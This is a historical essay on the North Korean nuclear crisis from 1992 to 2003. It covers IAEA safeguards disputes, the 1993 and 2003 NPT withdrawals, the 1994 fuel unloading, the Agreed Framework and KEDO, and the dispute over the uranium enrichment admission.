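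The photographs also showed an outdoor site with a pattern of round and square holes in concrete, typical of the waste stores that came with Soviet research reactors. Blix compared it to one at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad. North Korea had since buried its site, removed the road and planted trees and shrubs. Albright cites a US official who said that North Korea hid both sites shortly before inspections began, but Blix dated the burial of the outdoor site to the autumn of 1992, when inspectors were already visiting.

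Blix first asked for another informal visit, this time with permission to take samples. He thought North Korea would accept this more readily than a special inspection, which the IAEA had never requested at an undeclared site. At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December, the North Korean minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, did not refuse. But by January 1993 North Korea was objecting that both sites were military and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. On 9 February Blix formally requested a special inspection.

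According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), Article 73 of North Korea's safeguards agreement allows the agency to make a special inspection if it considers the state's information inadequate. The agency must consult the state first, and a dispute over access can go through a settlement procedure. But if the IAEA's governing board decides that access is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to act at once. The board did so on 25 February, without a vote, after seeing the photographs in a closed session. It told Blix to report back within a month. (Fischer says that North Korea had three months to comply, but that deadline is not in the text of the resolution.) Inspectors still had no way to enter the building if North Korea refused.

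### The notice of March 1993

Blix proposed that a team arrive on 16 March. On 10 March Choi replied that North Korea could not consider the proposal. The United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a large joint military exercise, and North Korea had declared a "state of semi-war". On 12 March North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the NPT to defend its "supreme interests", the phrase used in Article X.

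The same day, Blix reminded North Korea that the treaty and the safeguards agreement stayed in force during the three months' notice, so inspectors kept all their rights until 12 June. North Korea answered that it could not receive them. On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, declared that the IAEA could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, and reported both findings to the Security Council. North Korea admitted inspectors only once during the notice period, from 10 to 14 May, to maintain cameras and other equipment at the reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory.

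The Security Council passed one resolution during the three months, *Resolution 825 (1993)*, on 11 May. It called on North Korea to honour its treaty obligations and comply with its safeguards agreement, asked Blix to keep consulting, and urged other governments to encourage a positive response, but it imposed no penalty. The vote was thirteen to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. Peh and Park attribute the Council's failure to agree on more partly to the prospect of a Chinese veto.

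The United States then negotiated with North Korea directly. On 11 June 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea "suspended" it for as long as it considered necessary. Peh and Park write that North Korea had announced the withdrawal to create a crisis and bring the United States into direct talks. It got the talks and gave up very little for them, since it could claim to be one day from leaving whenever it chose. A legal dispute arose in 2003 over whether it could count the days of notice already served.

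### North Korea's account and its "unique status"

North Korea blamed the crisis on the United States and the IAEA. In its withdrawal statement, which the IAEA reproduced in full, it called Team Spirit a rehearsal for nuclear war and accused IAEA officials of helping the United States by demanding access to military sites on the strength of "fabricated" intelligence. It argued that if it opened one site, the United States would demand another, until all of North Korea's military installations were exposed to an enemy. It also complained that nobody had inspected American bases in South Korea, so it had no proof that the nuclear weapons there had been removed.

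Some of this was reasonable. The Korean War had ended in an armistice rather than a peace treaty, and the photographs came from North Korea's main adversary. A government in that position has good reason to worry about letting foreign intelligence agencies choose which of its buildings inspectors enter. Blix offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets during a visit, but North Korea turned him down.

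The charge of fabrication is much weaker. The inconsistencies emerged in July 1992 from material that inspectors had collected at a site North Korea had declared. The IAEA received the photographs that autumn, and Team Spirit resumed the following March. Even if the photographs had been forged, the plutonium and the waste would not have matched.

After suspending its withdrawal, North Korea claimed a "unique status" because it had neither left the treaty nor fully returned. Its ambassador to the United Nations, Pak (1994), set out this position in *Letter dated 21 April 1994 from the Permanent Representative*, which sent the Security Council a Foreign Ministry memorandum. North Korea argued that its safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993, so it would accept only the work needed for "continuity of safeguards". Inspectors could, for example, change camera tapes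 and check seals, but could not investigate what had happened before 1993. North Korea also claimed that IAEA officials had broken the agreement by inventing the inconsistencies, and that this entitled it to suspend the agreement under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

Article X provides for no such status, and a state that stops its withdrawal before the notice runs out has not left the treaty. The IAEA took this view and told North Korea that the agreement still applied. But the agency kept accepting restricted visits, because refusing them would have meant losing the cameras and seals as well. According to the memorandum, an American diplomat, Thomas Hubbard, said in December 1993 that the United States understood North Korea's "unique status". If the quotation is accurate, the United States was willing to set aside the legal question to keep the talks going.

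The visits became less useful. In August 1993 inspectors could do only part of their work, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993). By December Blix was reporting that the limited safeguards no longer gave any meaningful assurance that North Korea was using even its declared plants peacefully. In March 1994 North Korea let a team into all seven declared facilities but refused to let it take wipe samples from the glove boxes again.

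Pak's memorandum openly explained the refusal by claiming that new wipes would let the IAEA "frame up" inconsistencies as it had before. It also argued that the wipes had nothing to do with continuity of safeguards, which was only partly right. Plutonium with almost no americium would have shown that the plant had been running recently, which inspectors needed to know to verify continuity. But the same wipes could also have produced more evidence about 1989 and 1991.

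### The fuel unloading of 1994

The fuel still inside the 5 MWe reactor was the best remaining evidence. North Korea said that, apart from the damaged rods, virtually all of it was the original load from 1986, which would mean the rods had been there for eight years. If North Korea had secretly replaced the load in 1989, they had been there for only five, and measurements of their irradiation could have shown the difference.

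Inspectors could interpret the measurements only if they knew where in the core each rod had been. Fuel near the centre of a reactor receives several times more irradiation than fuel near the edge, so a lightly used rod might be a recent replacement or might have sat at the edge. The core contained about 7,700 rods of a possible 8,000, stacked up to ten deep in 812 channels. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred from known positions, and had been asking since April 1993 to observe the next refuelling.

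In April 1994 North Korea announced that it had shut down the reactor. On 12 May it told the IAEA that unloading had already begun. It let inspectors watch the rest of the unloading but did not let them select rods. It offered to let them take samples from the storage pond afterwards, but the inspectors refused because by then nobody could tell them which part of the core a rod had come from.

North Korea had said the work would take two months, but it had a second, faster unloading machine, which Western intelligence had not known about, and it ran the operation around the clock. By 27 May it had removed almost half the fuel. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed, and Blix wrote to the Security Council that the agency's ability to find out about past diversion had been "seriously eroded".

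North Korea may have had a technical reason to refuel the reactor, but that does not explain why it refused to let inspectors mark a few hundred fuel rods. If its account of the reactor was true, those rods were the best proof it could have offered. The refusal is strong evidence that North Korea was hiding something, but it does not show how much.

The unloading also created a more urgent problem, because North Korea now had the rods in a pond near a reprocessing plant. Albright estimated that they contained 25 kg of plutonium, give or take 8 kg, enough for four or five weapons. What happened to the rods depended on the agreements that followed.

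### Sanctions, the threat of war and Carter's visit

On 3 June the United States broke off talks and began seeking sanctions in the Security Council. China and Japan objected, so the United States instead proposed sanctions that would tighten in stages. On 10 June the IAEA's board suspended its non-medical technical aid to North Korea, worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea responded three days later by leaving the IAEA. This did not release it from the NPT or from its safeguards agreement, and inspectors stayed to watch the fuel.

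North Korea repeated an earlier warning that sanctions would mean war. American officials considered air strikes on the country's nuclear installations but decided against them because of the likely consequences, according to Peh and Park.

On 17 June the former US president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang to meet Kim Il Sung. According to Fischer, he came back with a North Korean offer to leave the reactor empty, leave the fuel unprocessed and let the inspectors remain. In return North Korea wanted, among other things, diplomatic recognition, a promise that the United States would not attack it, and access to American nuclear power technology. On 22 June President Clinton announced that North Korea had agreed to a freeze and that the United States would suspend its push for sanctions, on which the Council had still not voted. Kim died on 8 July, but the talks resumed in August.

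### Did the treaty work?

Peh and Park argue that the treaty worked in North Korea, contrary to the usual verdict, because the IAEA caught the country's false declaration and took it to the Security Council. In their view, the NPT and the IAEA were designed to detect violations and give other governments credible evidence to act on, not to force states to comply, so it makes little sense to judge them by whether states complied. They divide this work into screening (learning about a state's intentions from what it joins or refuses to join), monitoring and verification.

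The IAEA had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. In North Korea in 1992, it found undeclared reprocessing within months, largely by analysing samples from a plant that North Korea had chosen to show it. Security Council Resolution 825 asked North Korea to comply with the IAEA board's demand, so the Council did not have to rely on American intelligence. Because inspectors stayed in 1994, everyone knew where the unloaded fuel was, which gave the United States something definite to bargain over.

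The argument about screening is less convincing. Peh and Park say that North Korea's refusal to join the treaty in the 1970s revealed its attitude, but it joined in 1985. Joining made North Korea look less dangerous while it was becoming more dangerous. Albright writes that international interest in the Yongbyon reactor faded after North Korea joined, even once the reactor was running.

Inspectors also discovered the three campaigns years too late to meet the IAEA's stated aim of timely detection. North Korea had already carried out all three before inspectors first took samples. The delay was mostly the result of letting North Korea put off inspections for so long.

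Peh and Park also call the findings "definitive technical proof" of deception. The findings come close to proving deception about the number of campaigns, but not about the amount of plutonium. The amount mattered more because a few undeclared grams would have broken the rules, while 8 kg could have been enough for a bomb. The IAEA never managed to verify the initial report.

Detection also made further detection harder. North Korea learned from the 1992 swipe samples what such samples could reveal, and refused to allow more. It withdrew its open invitation to visit once the IAEA had identified the waste sites, and it mixed up the fuel rods as it unloaded them after the IAEA explained why it needed their order preserved. An inspected state that can refuse access without being punished will tend to refuse, since it learns from each discovery what to hide next.

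Peh and Park accept that enforcement was limited, but blame the Security Council and its members. That is fair to the IAEA, whose board confirmed Blix's request within days and reported North Korea promptly, but it is a weaker defence of the treaty as a whole. Peh and Park themselves say that detection is valuable because it makes enforcement possible, and here fifteen months of findings led to a resolution without penalties and a draft on sanctions that never came to a vote.

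A bargain with the United States kept North Korea from separating the plutonium in the unloaded fuel. In Fischer's reading, the American government decided that it could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, but could not accept any more reprocessing, even if it was fully declared and safeguarded. The NPT would have allowed safeguarded reprocessing, so the United States had to give North Korea something in return for accepting a stricter rule.

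## The Agreed Framework, 1994 to 2002

The talks that resumed after Kim Il Sung's death ended in Geneva on 21 October 1994. The American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, and North Korea's first vice foreign minister, Kang Sok Ju, signed a short document called the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to stop its plutonium programme at once and dismantle it later. The United States promised to arrange deliveries of fuel oil and the construction of two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each. North Korea had been trying to get a foreign power reactor since 1967.

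### The order of the steps

Neither government trusted the other enough to fulfill all its commitments first, so the negotiators divided the exchange into stages. "The World and Japan" Database has the full text of the *Agreed Framework* (1994).

| Stage | United States and its partners | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | | Freezes its reactors and related plants and lets the IAEA monitor them |
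| Within three months | Begin oil deliveries and reduce barriers to trade | Reduces barriers to trade |
| Until the first new reactor is complete | Supply 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year | Keeps the freeze and stays in the NPT |
| Once a "significant portion" of the reactor project is complete | Hold back the key nuclear parts | Comes into full compliance with its safeguards agreement |
| After full compliance | Deliver the key nuclear parts | Begins sending its used fuel abroad |
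| Reactor project complete (target date 2003) | Hand over two working reactors | Finishes dismantling its own reactors and related plants |

The Agreed Framework requires the two sides to dispose of the used fuel without reprocessing it in North Korea, but gives no date. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* links the fuel's removal to the arrival of the first key reactor parts. The later reactor contract defined a "significant portion" of the project as the first reactor's containment structure, turbine building and other auxiliary buildings, without the nuclear systems inside.

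North Korea had to act first, but only by freezing its nuclear program. It did not have to give up anything permanently until foreign companies had built most of the first power station. The United States likewise held back parts the reactors needed to run. Meanwhile, the IAEA had to wait for answers that North Korea had owed it since 1992 about the plutonium from 1989 to 1991. American officials expected the wait to last until about 1999. The deal was therefore stricter than the NPT on reprocessing but more lenient about accounting for past nuclear activity.

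The Agreed Framework was also not legally binding. State Department officials told Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, that they had wanted to be free to respond to North Korea's conduct (GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 1996). They pointed out that the preamble uses "decided" for the two governments' commitment to act, where a treaty would normally use "agreed".

### A programme under seal

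IAEA inspectors arrived at the frozen facilities on 23 November 1994. Within five days they confirmed that North Korea had shut down the 5 MWe reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel plant, and had stopped work on the two larger reactors. The agency kept inspectors in the country continuously from then on. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), they relied mainly on tamper-evident seals, but also used cameras and inspections announced 20 minutes to an hour ahead. A few times a year they photographed the unfinished reactors and compared the pictures with earlier ones. The IAEA was confident that none of the five facilities was operating or being expanded.

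However, nobody disabled any of the equipment. The reprocessing plant separated plutonium in mixer-settlers, tanks where two liquids mix, plutonium passes from one to the other, and the liquids separate again. North Korea told the IAEA that it had to run the mixers regularly so that they would still work if the Agreed Framework collapsed. The agency let it run them briefly each month while inspectors watched.

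The used fuel also stayed in North Korea. A US-funded team sealed the roughly 8,000 rods from the 1994 unloading into canisters between April 1996 and April 2000. The canisters protected the rods from further corrosion in the pond, which North Korea could otherwise have cited as a safety reason to reprocess them. Carnegie Endowment (2003) estimated that the rods contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, close to Albright's 1994 estimate. *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea* (Albright and Higgins, 2000) estimated that the nearby reprocessing plant could separate 60 to 70 kg a year. At that rate, North Korea could have extracted 25 kg in four to five months and enough for a first bomb in about one month, so its breakout time was about as short in 2002 as in 1994.

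The phrase "under treaty protection" fits this period better than the 1980s. North Korea kept declared, inspected plants in working order, and the United States, its main adversary, had agreed that it could. But during these years North Korea only preserved its existing plutonium capability and did not build it up.

Meanwhile, the evidence of North Korea's past nuclear activity deteriorated. North Korea refused to let inspectors take wipe samples at the reprocessing plant or install instruments to detect changes to the liquid waste in its tanks. It also refused to let them measure the plutonium in the rods as technicians put the rods into canisters. Some of the radioactive isotopes that could reveal a rod's history decay within years, so the IAEA warned repeatedly from 1995 that any chance of checking the 1992 declaration "might be lost". North Korea answered that the Agreed Framework did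 not require any of this yet. American officials conceded to GAO that the text did not mention preserving evidence, though they thought it implied that North Korea should do so.

This stemmed from the old disagreement over whether the safeguards agreement still applied. North Korea now held that inspectors were at Yongbyon only because of the Agreed Framework, and that they would lose their right to stay if that deal with the United States ended.

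### KEDO and the missing reactors

In March 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to supply the oil and build the reactors. Construction was expected to cost more than $4 billion. South Korea and Japan were to finance most of it, and North Korea was to repay the cost without interest. The United States paid the largest share of the oil bill. The European Union joined KEDO's board in 1997.

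KEDO delivered nearly all the oil, though often late. The schedule was 150,000 tons in the first year and 500,000 in each year after that, or 3.15 million tons in total by October 2001. KEDO had delivered about 3.10 million tons by the end of December 2001 (KEDO 2002), and it made up the shortfall in February. But it struggled to pay for the oil. A U.S. Senate subcommittee heard in 1998 that KEDO was $47 million in debt and behind on deliveries. The annual cost of the oil rose from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million (Congressional Research Service 2002).

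The oil was meant to replace the energy that North Korea lost through the freeze. Burning 500,000 tons a year in power stations would generate roughly 200 megawatts around the clock, close to what all three gas-graphite reactors could have supplied. However, only the smallest reactor was working, and GAO reported that the reactors were apparently not connected to a power grid. The oil therefore compensated North Korea mostly for electricity it had hoped to produce. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reported in 1999 that, according to an estimate by a KEDO consultant, the oil met 45% of the country's needs for that fuel in 1996.

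The reactor project went much worse. The two sides had hoped to conclude a supply contract within six months but took fourteen. KEDO broke ground at Kumho, on the east coast, in August 1997, but it didn't sign the main construction contract until 15 December 1999. The contract was worth $4.182 billion and took effect the following February, according to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*. Workers levelled a 60-metre mountain, built a harbour and dug out the foundations. They poured the first concrete on 7 August 2002, less than five months before the start of 2003, the target year. The Arms Control Association thought the first reactor could not have run before 2008, and the Congressional Research Service reported a general expectation of "well beyond 2010".

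Both sides caused delays. North Korea's test of a long-range missile in 1998 strained relations with the countries funding the project. In April 2000 North Korea withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site in a dispute over pay, and KEDO's contractor brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan and had to build housing for them. On KEDO's side, the company that had supplied turbines for the South Korean model plant declined to take part, so the contractor had to find another. KEDO did not send North Korea a draft agreement on liability for nuclear accidents until October 2001. North Korea's power grid also needed an upgrade costing up to $750 million before it could carry the new electricity, and nobody had agreed to pay for it.

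The order of the steps caused some of the trouble. The IAEA needed three to four years to check the 1992 declaration, and KEDO could not deliver the key parts until the agency had finished. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to start early. North Korea insisted on waiting until the buildings were up, as the text allowed, but that delay would have left a nearly finished power station idle for years. American officials told GAO that North Korea saw the delay as leverage to ensure it got its reactors. In August 2002 an American envoy, Jack Pritchard, attended the ceremony at Kumho and repeated a warning that the United States would suspend the deal unless North Korea began cooperating with the IAEA.

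The political promises fared little better. The United States was supposed to reduce trade barriers within three months, but did not lift most of the relevant sanctions until June 2000. The two countries never opened the planned liaison offices. The United States had also promised "formal assurances" against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and in October 2000 the two governments declared that neither had hostile intent towards the other. But in January 2002 President George W. Bush placed North Korea in an "axis of evil", and soon afterwards the press obtained a secret Pentagon review that listed the country among possible nuclear targets. The listing was hard to reconcile with the promised assurances, and *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Makhijani, Deller and Burroughs, 2003) considers it a violation of the Agreed Framework.

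### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

GAO estimated in 1996 that the three gas-graphite reactors would have made about 207 kg of plutonium a year if North Korea had finished them. The CIA estimated about 281 kg in a short paper for Congress in November 2002, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online. Albright and Higgins calculated 280 kg if the reactors ran 85% of the time, and 210 kg if the two larger ones ran only 60% of the time. They assumed 5 kg of weapons-grade plutonium per bomb, which gives 40 to 55 bombs a year.

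They also thought that all three reactors would probably have been working by about 2000. Three years at those rates, to the end of 2002, would have produced 630 to 840 kg of plutonium, enough for about 125 to 170 bombs. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, was more cautious, saying in 2003 that North Korea might already have had as many as 100 without the deal.

These figures are probably too high. They count plutonium inside used fuel, and North Korea would have had to separate it. The reprocessing plant could separate 60 to 70 kg a year, or twice that with a second line that was nearly ready, so North Korea would have needed to expand it again to keep up with the reactors. The larger reactors may also have been further from completion than American officials believed. The US defence secretary told Congress that North Korea would finish them in 1995 and 1996, but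 North Korea told the IAEA that it had made only half the graphite blocks for the 50 MWe reactor and none for the 200 MWe one. The IAEA could not rule out hidden blocks, but North Korea never completed either reactor after the freeze ended.

A safer estimate leaves the larger reactors out. Over eight years the 5 MWe reactor could have produced:

8 years × 6 kg ≈ 48 kg

The 25 kg of plutonium in the stored rods brings the total to 73 kg, enough for fourteen bombs at 5 kg each or nine at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg. The freeze kept North Korea from obtaining at least this much, assuming it would have run the reactor reasonably well and separated all the plutonium. The actual amount depends on how soon it could have finished the 50 MWe reactor, which by itself would have produced enough for several more bombs each year.

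Critics in Congress argued that the deal would make things worse in the long run. In April 2000 the House Policy Committee, chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox, stated that the new light-water reactors would make enough plutonium for 65 bombs a year. Albright and Higgins accept this figure because the two reactors would discharge about 500 kg of plutonium a year, and a crude bomb needs around 8 kg of such plutonium. But the committee had left the 200 MWe reactor out of its comparison. North Korea's reprocessing plant was also designed for metal fuel and could not process the oxide fuel of a light-water reactor without extensive changes. The supply contract banned reprocessing and let KEDO demand the used fuel back.

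A ban in a contract would not have stopped a government that had decided to break it. The technical obstacles were more dependable, since a new or rebuilt reprocessing plant would have been hard to hide.

### The uranium programme

A state can also make bombs from highly enriched uranium, which requires neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant. Uranium is usually enriched in gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 gathers near the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant passes it through hundreds or thousands of them. The plant can fit in an ordinary-looking building and gives off little heat, so satellites are much less likely to find it than a reactor.

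North Korea appears to have got its first centrifuges from Pakistan. The Nautilus Institute reports that in 1997 Pakistan gave it some centrifuges, along with data on building and testing a uranium bomb, in exchange for missile technology. This account is third-hand, because the institute relies on the journalist Seymour Hersh's description in the *New Yorker* of a CIA report from June 2002.

The CIA's paper of November 2002 dates the main effort later, estimating that North Korea began developing a centrifuge programme in about 2000 and started looking for materials in large quantities in 2001. The agency had also "recently learned" that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* reports that some Bush administration officials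 thought North Korea might have enough centrifuges by January 2004 to start making six bombs' worth a year. The estimates varied because nobody knew when the work had begun. Fox News' *U.S. Fears Nuclear Weapons Production Line in North Korea* notes that it was not clear that American intelligence even knew where the plant was.

If North Korea bought centrifuges in 1997, it was preparing a second route to a bomb while Bill Clinton was president and KEDO was breaking ground at Kumho, so Bush's hostility cannot explain why it started. But the large purchases of 2001 came when the reactors were years late and a new American government was reconsidering the whole policy. The evidence does not settle whether North Korea began with a small hedge and expanded it as the deal went badly, or planned all along to replace the plutonium programme with a hidden one.

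The Agreed Framework does not mention enrichment, and its freeze covers the graphite reactors and "related facilities". But it commits North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 joint declaration in which the two Koreas renounced enrichment and reprocessing plants. A secret enrichment plant plainly conflicted with that commitment. A plant intended for weapons would also have violated the NPT, although the treaty is usually read as allowing enrichment under inspection.

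### What Kang said to Kelly

James Kelly, the US assistant secretary of state for East Asia, went to Pyongyang on 3 October 2002 and described the visit to reporters the next month (U.S. State Department, *Kelly Says U.S. Has Not Made Final Decision on N. Korea*, 2002). He first told a vice foreign minister, Kim Gye Gwan, that the United States knew about a secret enrichment programme and that North Korea had to dismantle it before relations could improve. Kelly asked Kim to take time before replying, but Kim called the charge a fabrication almost at once.

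The next day Kelly met Kang, who had signed the Agreed Framework. According to Kelly, Kang talked from the start, mentioned the uranium project eight times, made clear that it was going ahead, and said American misconduct had nullified the Agreed Framework. Early press reports said Kelly had forced the admission by presenting evidence. Kelly denied this and said he had shown none. He had a verbatim record of Kang's words but refused to release it.

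North Korea has since denied that Kang admitted anything. Several Americans who were in the room disagree. Tong Kim (2007), the delegation's interpreter, writes in *Off the Record on HEU* (highly enriched uranium) that he and two colleagues heard Kang in Korean as well as through the North Korean interpreter and understood him to be acknowledging the charge. Tong Kim bases this on everything Kang said, not on a single sentence. Straub (2010), in *North Korea Has Uranium Enrichment Program*, concedes that Kang never said outright that the country had such a programme, but thinks he meant the Americans to conclude that it did. Pritchard, who was also there, later told the Los Angeles Times, "I heard what I heard" (*Ending Crisis Not Urgent for N. Korea, Expert Is Told*).

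Kang's exact words remain in dispute. The Korea Times (2010) quotes a version from a book by the Japanese journalist Yoichi Funabashi, in which Kang asked, "What is wrong with us having our own uranium enrichment program?" North Korea's own versions changed. In October 2002 it said Kang had claimed a right to nuclear weapons and to something more powerful still. At talks in August 2003 it said he had spoken of having something more powerful than what enrichment could produce, and in October 2003 of something more powerful than nuclear weapons. Tong Kim points out these shifts, which make the denials less credible. The American refusal to publish the record does not help the American case, but several witnesses agree, so Kang probably meant to admit an enrichment effort of some kind.

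He did not say how far the programme had got, and Tong Kim confirms that nobody discussed this. Selig Harrison, an American journalist and Korea specialist, argued in *Did North Korea Cheat?* that the United States had built a worst-case assessment on limited and inconclusive intelligence. The Vindicator's *U.S. to raise estimate of suspected weapons* reported in 2004 that officials were still predicting a working plant by 2007. In February 2007, however, the intelligence official Joseph DeTrani told the Senate that the government had become less sure about the programme, according to KPBS's *Questions Arise over 2002 CIA Report on N. Korea* (2007).

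Tong Kim replies that these doubts do not undermine Kelly's accusation, since Kelly had said only that North Korea was pursuing enrichment, not that it was producing uranium. That is a fair defence of Kelly but not of the CIA's forecast. North Korea showed American visitors a working enrichment plant in 2010, so the sceptics were wrong if they doubted that it wanted one, but they were right that nobody in 2002 could say with much confidence how close it was to having one.

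### Eight years gained, or a violator paid

Critics of the Agreed Framework had argued from the beginning that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and received oil, reactors and several more years of secrecy about its past, while states that kept the rules received nothing comparable. They also feared that North Korea would exploit the lack of fixed dates. The enrichment programme seemed to prove them right, because North Korea had taken the oil while looking for another way to build a bomb.

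The officials who negotiated the deal told GAO that North Korea would not have accepted earlier inspections. They added that the United States would lose little if North Korea cheated, because North Korea would have only modest amounts of oil and the "empty shells" of two reactors, and its plutonium programme would have been frozen in the meantime. Most of this proved correct. By late 2002 North Korea had foundations at Kumho but no reactor parts. It had received more than 3 million tons of oil, which was not a modest amount for a country of its size, but the freeze had kept it from making enough plutonium for at least nine bombs.

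But the officials left out that North Korea would keep the rods, the reprocessing plant and the trained staff. The evidence about 1989 had also been decaying for eight years. The freeze postponed the danger, and only the later stages of the deal, which neither side reached, could have reduced it. If KEDO had poured concrete in 1998, North Korea would have had to choose between opening its records and losing the reactors. Because of the long delays, nobody knows which it would have chosen.

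Two accounts suggest that parts of the administration wanted to end the deal regardless of the enrichment intelligence. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later wrote that the intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". Tong Kim rejects the idea that anyone invented the intelligence, but thinks American policy had probably begun to harden before Kang spoke and doubts that a denial would have changed it.

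There was also a serious argument for ending the agreement. Soon after the signing, Gallucci and the secretaries of state and defence told Congress that secret nuclear work would end America's obligations, according to the Congressional Research Service. Continuing to pay after discovering such work would have taught North Korea that it could cheat without penalty.

The timing is a stronger argument for keeping the freeze. The CIA estimated that the uranium plant could be fully operational by mid-decade at the earliest. The plutonium in the stored rods was only a few months from being usable, and only the freeze kept it there. In the same paper, the CIA warned that if North Korea abandoned the deal, it could recover enough plutonium from the rods for several more weapons. The United States could have kept the freeze in place while demanding an end to enrichment, perhaps by slowing oil deliveries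 or stopping work on the reactors. North Korea might have refused, but the United States would have lost little by trying. Instead, it risked losing the freeze on the plutonium in order to punish North Korea for the slower uranium program.

### The oil stops

On the night of 13 November 2002, Bush decided to suspend the oil shipments, according to CBS News. KEDO's board met in New York the next day. A tanker carrying about 47,000 tons was already at sea and had slowed to await the decision. After a long debate, the board let it deliver its cargo but suspended all shipments from December (Los Angeles Times, *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea*, 2002). KEDO (2002) said future shipments would depend on North Korea taking "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle its uranium programme completely, and that it would review its other work, including the reactors.

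The suspension may not have caused an immediate shortage. At the end of 2001 North Korea had about 296,000 tons of KEDO's oil in storage, enough for nearly eight months at the rate it was burning the oil. But the oil deliveries were the only major promise the United States was still keeping more or less on schedule.

Kelly said on 19 November that the United States had made no final decision about the Agreed Framework. Two days later North Korea's Foreign Ministry called the suspension a "wanton violation" of the framework, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *'Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse'* (2002). North Korea's first practical response was to stop KEDO from monitoring how the oil was used. At the end of November the frozen plants were still shut and the IAEA's inspectors were still at Yongbyon.

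## The withdrawal of January 2003 and the dispute over its legality

While KEDO was debating the oil shipments, the IAEA was trying to find out whether the American report of a secret uranium enrichment programme was true. It wrote to North Korea on 17 and 18 October 2002 to ask, and on 29 November its board demanded an answer. On 4 December North Korea's foreign minister replied that his government could not accept the board's resolution, but he did not say whether the report was true.

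### The end of the freeze

On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze in order to generate electricity. It asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras and warned that it would act alone if the agency did not. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, described the following weeks in *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). He did not dispute that North Korea could run its reactor, which the NPT allows under inspection, and he proposed that experts meet to plan a change from monitoring the freeze to ordinary safeguards. North Korea replied on 14 December that the freeze was part of its deal with the United States and not a matter to discuss with the IAEA.

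| Date in December 2002 | What North Korea did |
|---|---|
| 21 | Cut most of the seals at the 5 MWe reactor and disabled surveillance equipment |
| 22 | Cut all the seals and disabled all the cameras at the pond holding the 8,000 used fuel rods |
| 23 | Cut seals at the fuel plant |
| 23 and 24 | Removed seals and disabled cameras at the reprocessing plant, where a little plutonium powder was in storage |
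| 27 | Told the IAEA that its inspectors had to leave |

Only two inspectors remained by then, and ElBaradei arranged for them to leave on 31 December, less than three weeks after the process began.

The electricity argument was weak because the only finished reactor could have replaced very little of the energy the oil had supplied. North Korea also said it was preparing the reprocessing plant to safely handle used fuel from its future power stations. But nobody had worked on those stations for eight years, and the only large stock of fuel ready for the plant was in the pond.

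On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's board deplored these steps "in the strongest terms" and called on North Korea to let the inspectors return and, as a first step, to meet IAEA officials. The resolution did not refer the matter to the Security Council (IAEA 2003). ElBaradei said that North Korea had a matter of weeks to cooperate. North Korea announced its withdrawal on 10 January.

### The statement of 10 January 2003

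*Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea on Withdraw* (2003) largely blames the United States for the withdrawal. It says the Bush administration had put North Korea in the "axis of evil", made it a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack, stopped oil deliveries and refused to negotiate a non-aggression treaty. It also calls the IAEA a "servant and spokesman" of the United States. It then declares an "automatic and immediate effectuation" of the withdrawal that North Korea had suspended in 1993, and says that the safeguards agreement no longer binds the country.

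The statement also gave an assurance that North Korea had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" and that its nuclear activities "at this stage" would serve only peaceful purposes such as electricity. North Korea offered to prove this through a separate arrangement with the United States. The words "at this stage" left room for a later change in policy. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) reports that North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations, Pak Gil Yon, used them again the same day and added that what happened next would "entirely depend on the United States".

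The state news agency, KCNA (2003), published a longer defence eleven days later. It argued that North Korea would have accepted full inspections and "returned to the treaty" if the light-water reactors had arrived on time. It also claimed that North Korea chose graphite reactors after its 1985 agreement with the Soviet Union failed. That cannot be right, because construction of the 5 MWe graphite reactor began in 1979.

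The White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, called the announcement "secondary" to the news that North Korea had been violating the treaty, in remarks reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*. He had a point in practical terms, since the inspectors had already left, but the withdrawal affected what the IAEA could lawfully demand from then on.

### The referral and the Security Council's inaction

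On 12 February the board declared North Korea in "further non-compliance" and reported it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The resolution (IAEA, 2003) affirms that the safeguards agreement "remains binding and in force". Rich Carlson (2003), in *The crisis in North Korea*, explains that the agreement was still in force because Article X requires three months' notice, during which a departing state keeps all its obligations. If the withdrawal had taken effect in January, the board could still have reported what happened in December, but it could not have demanded that the inspectors return.

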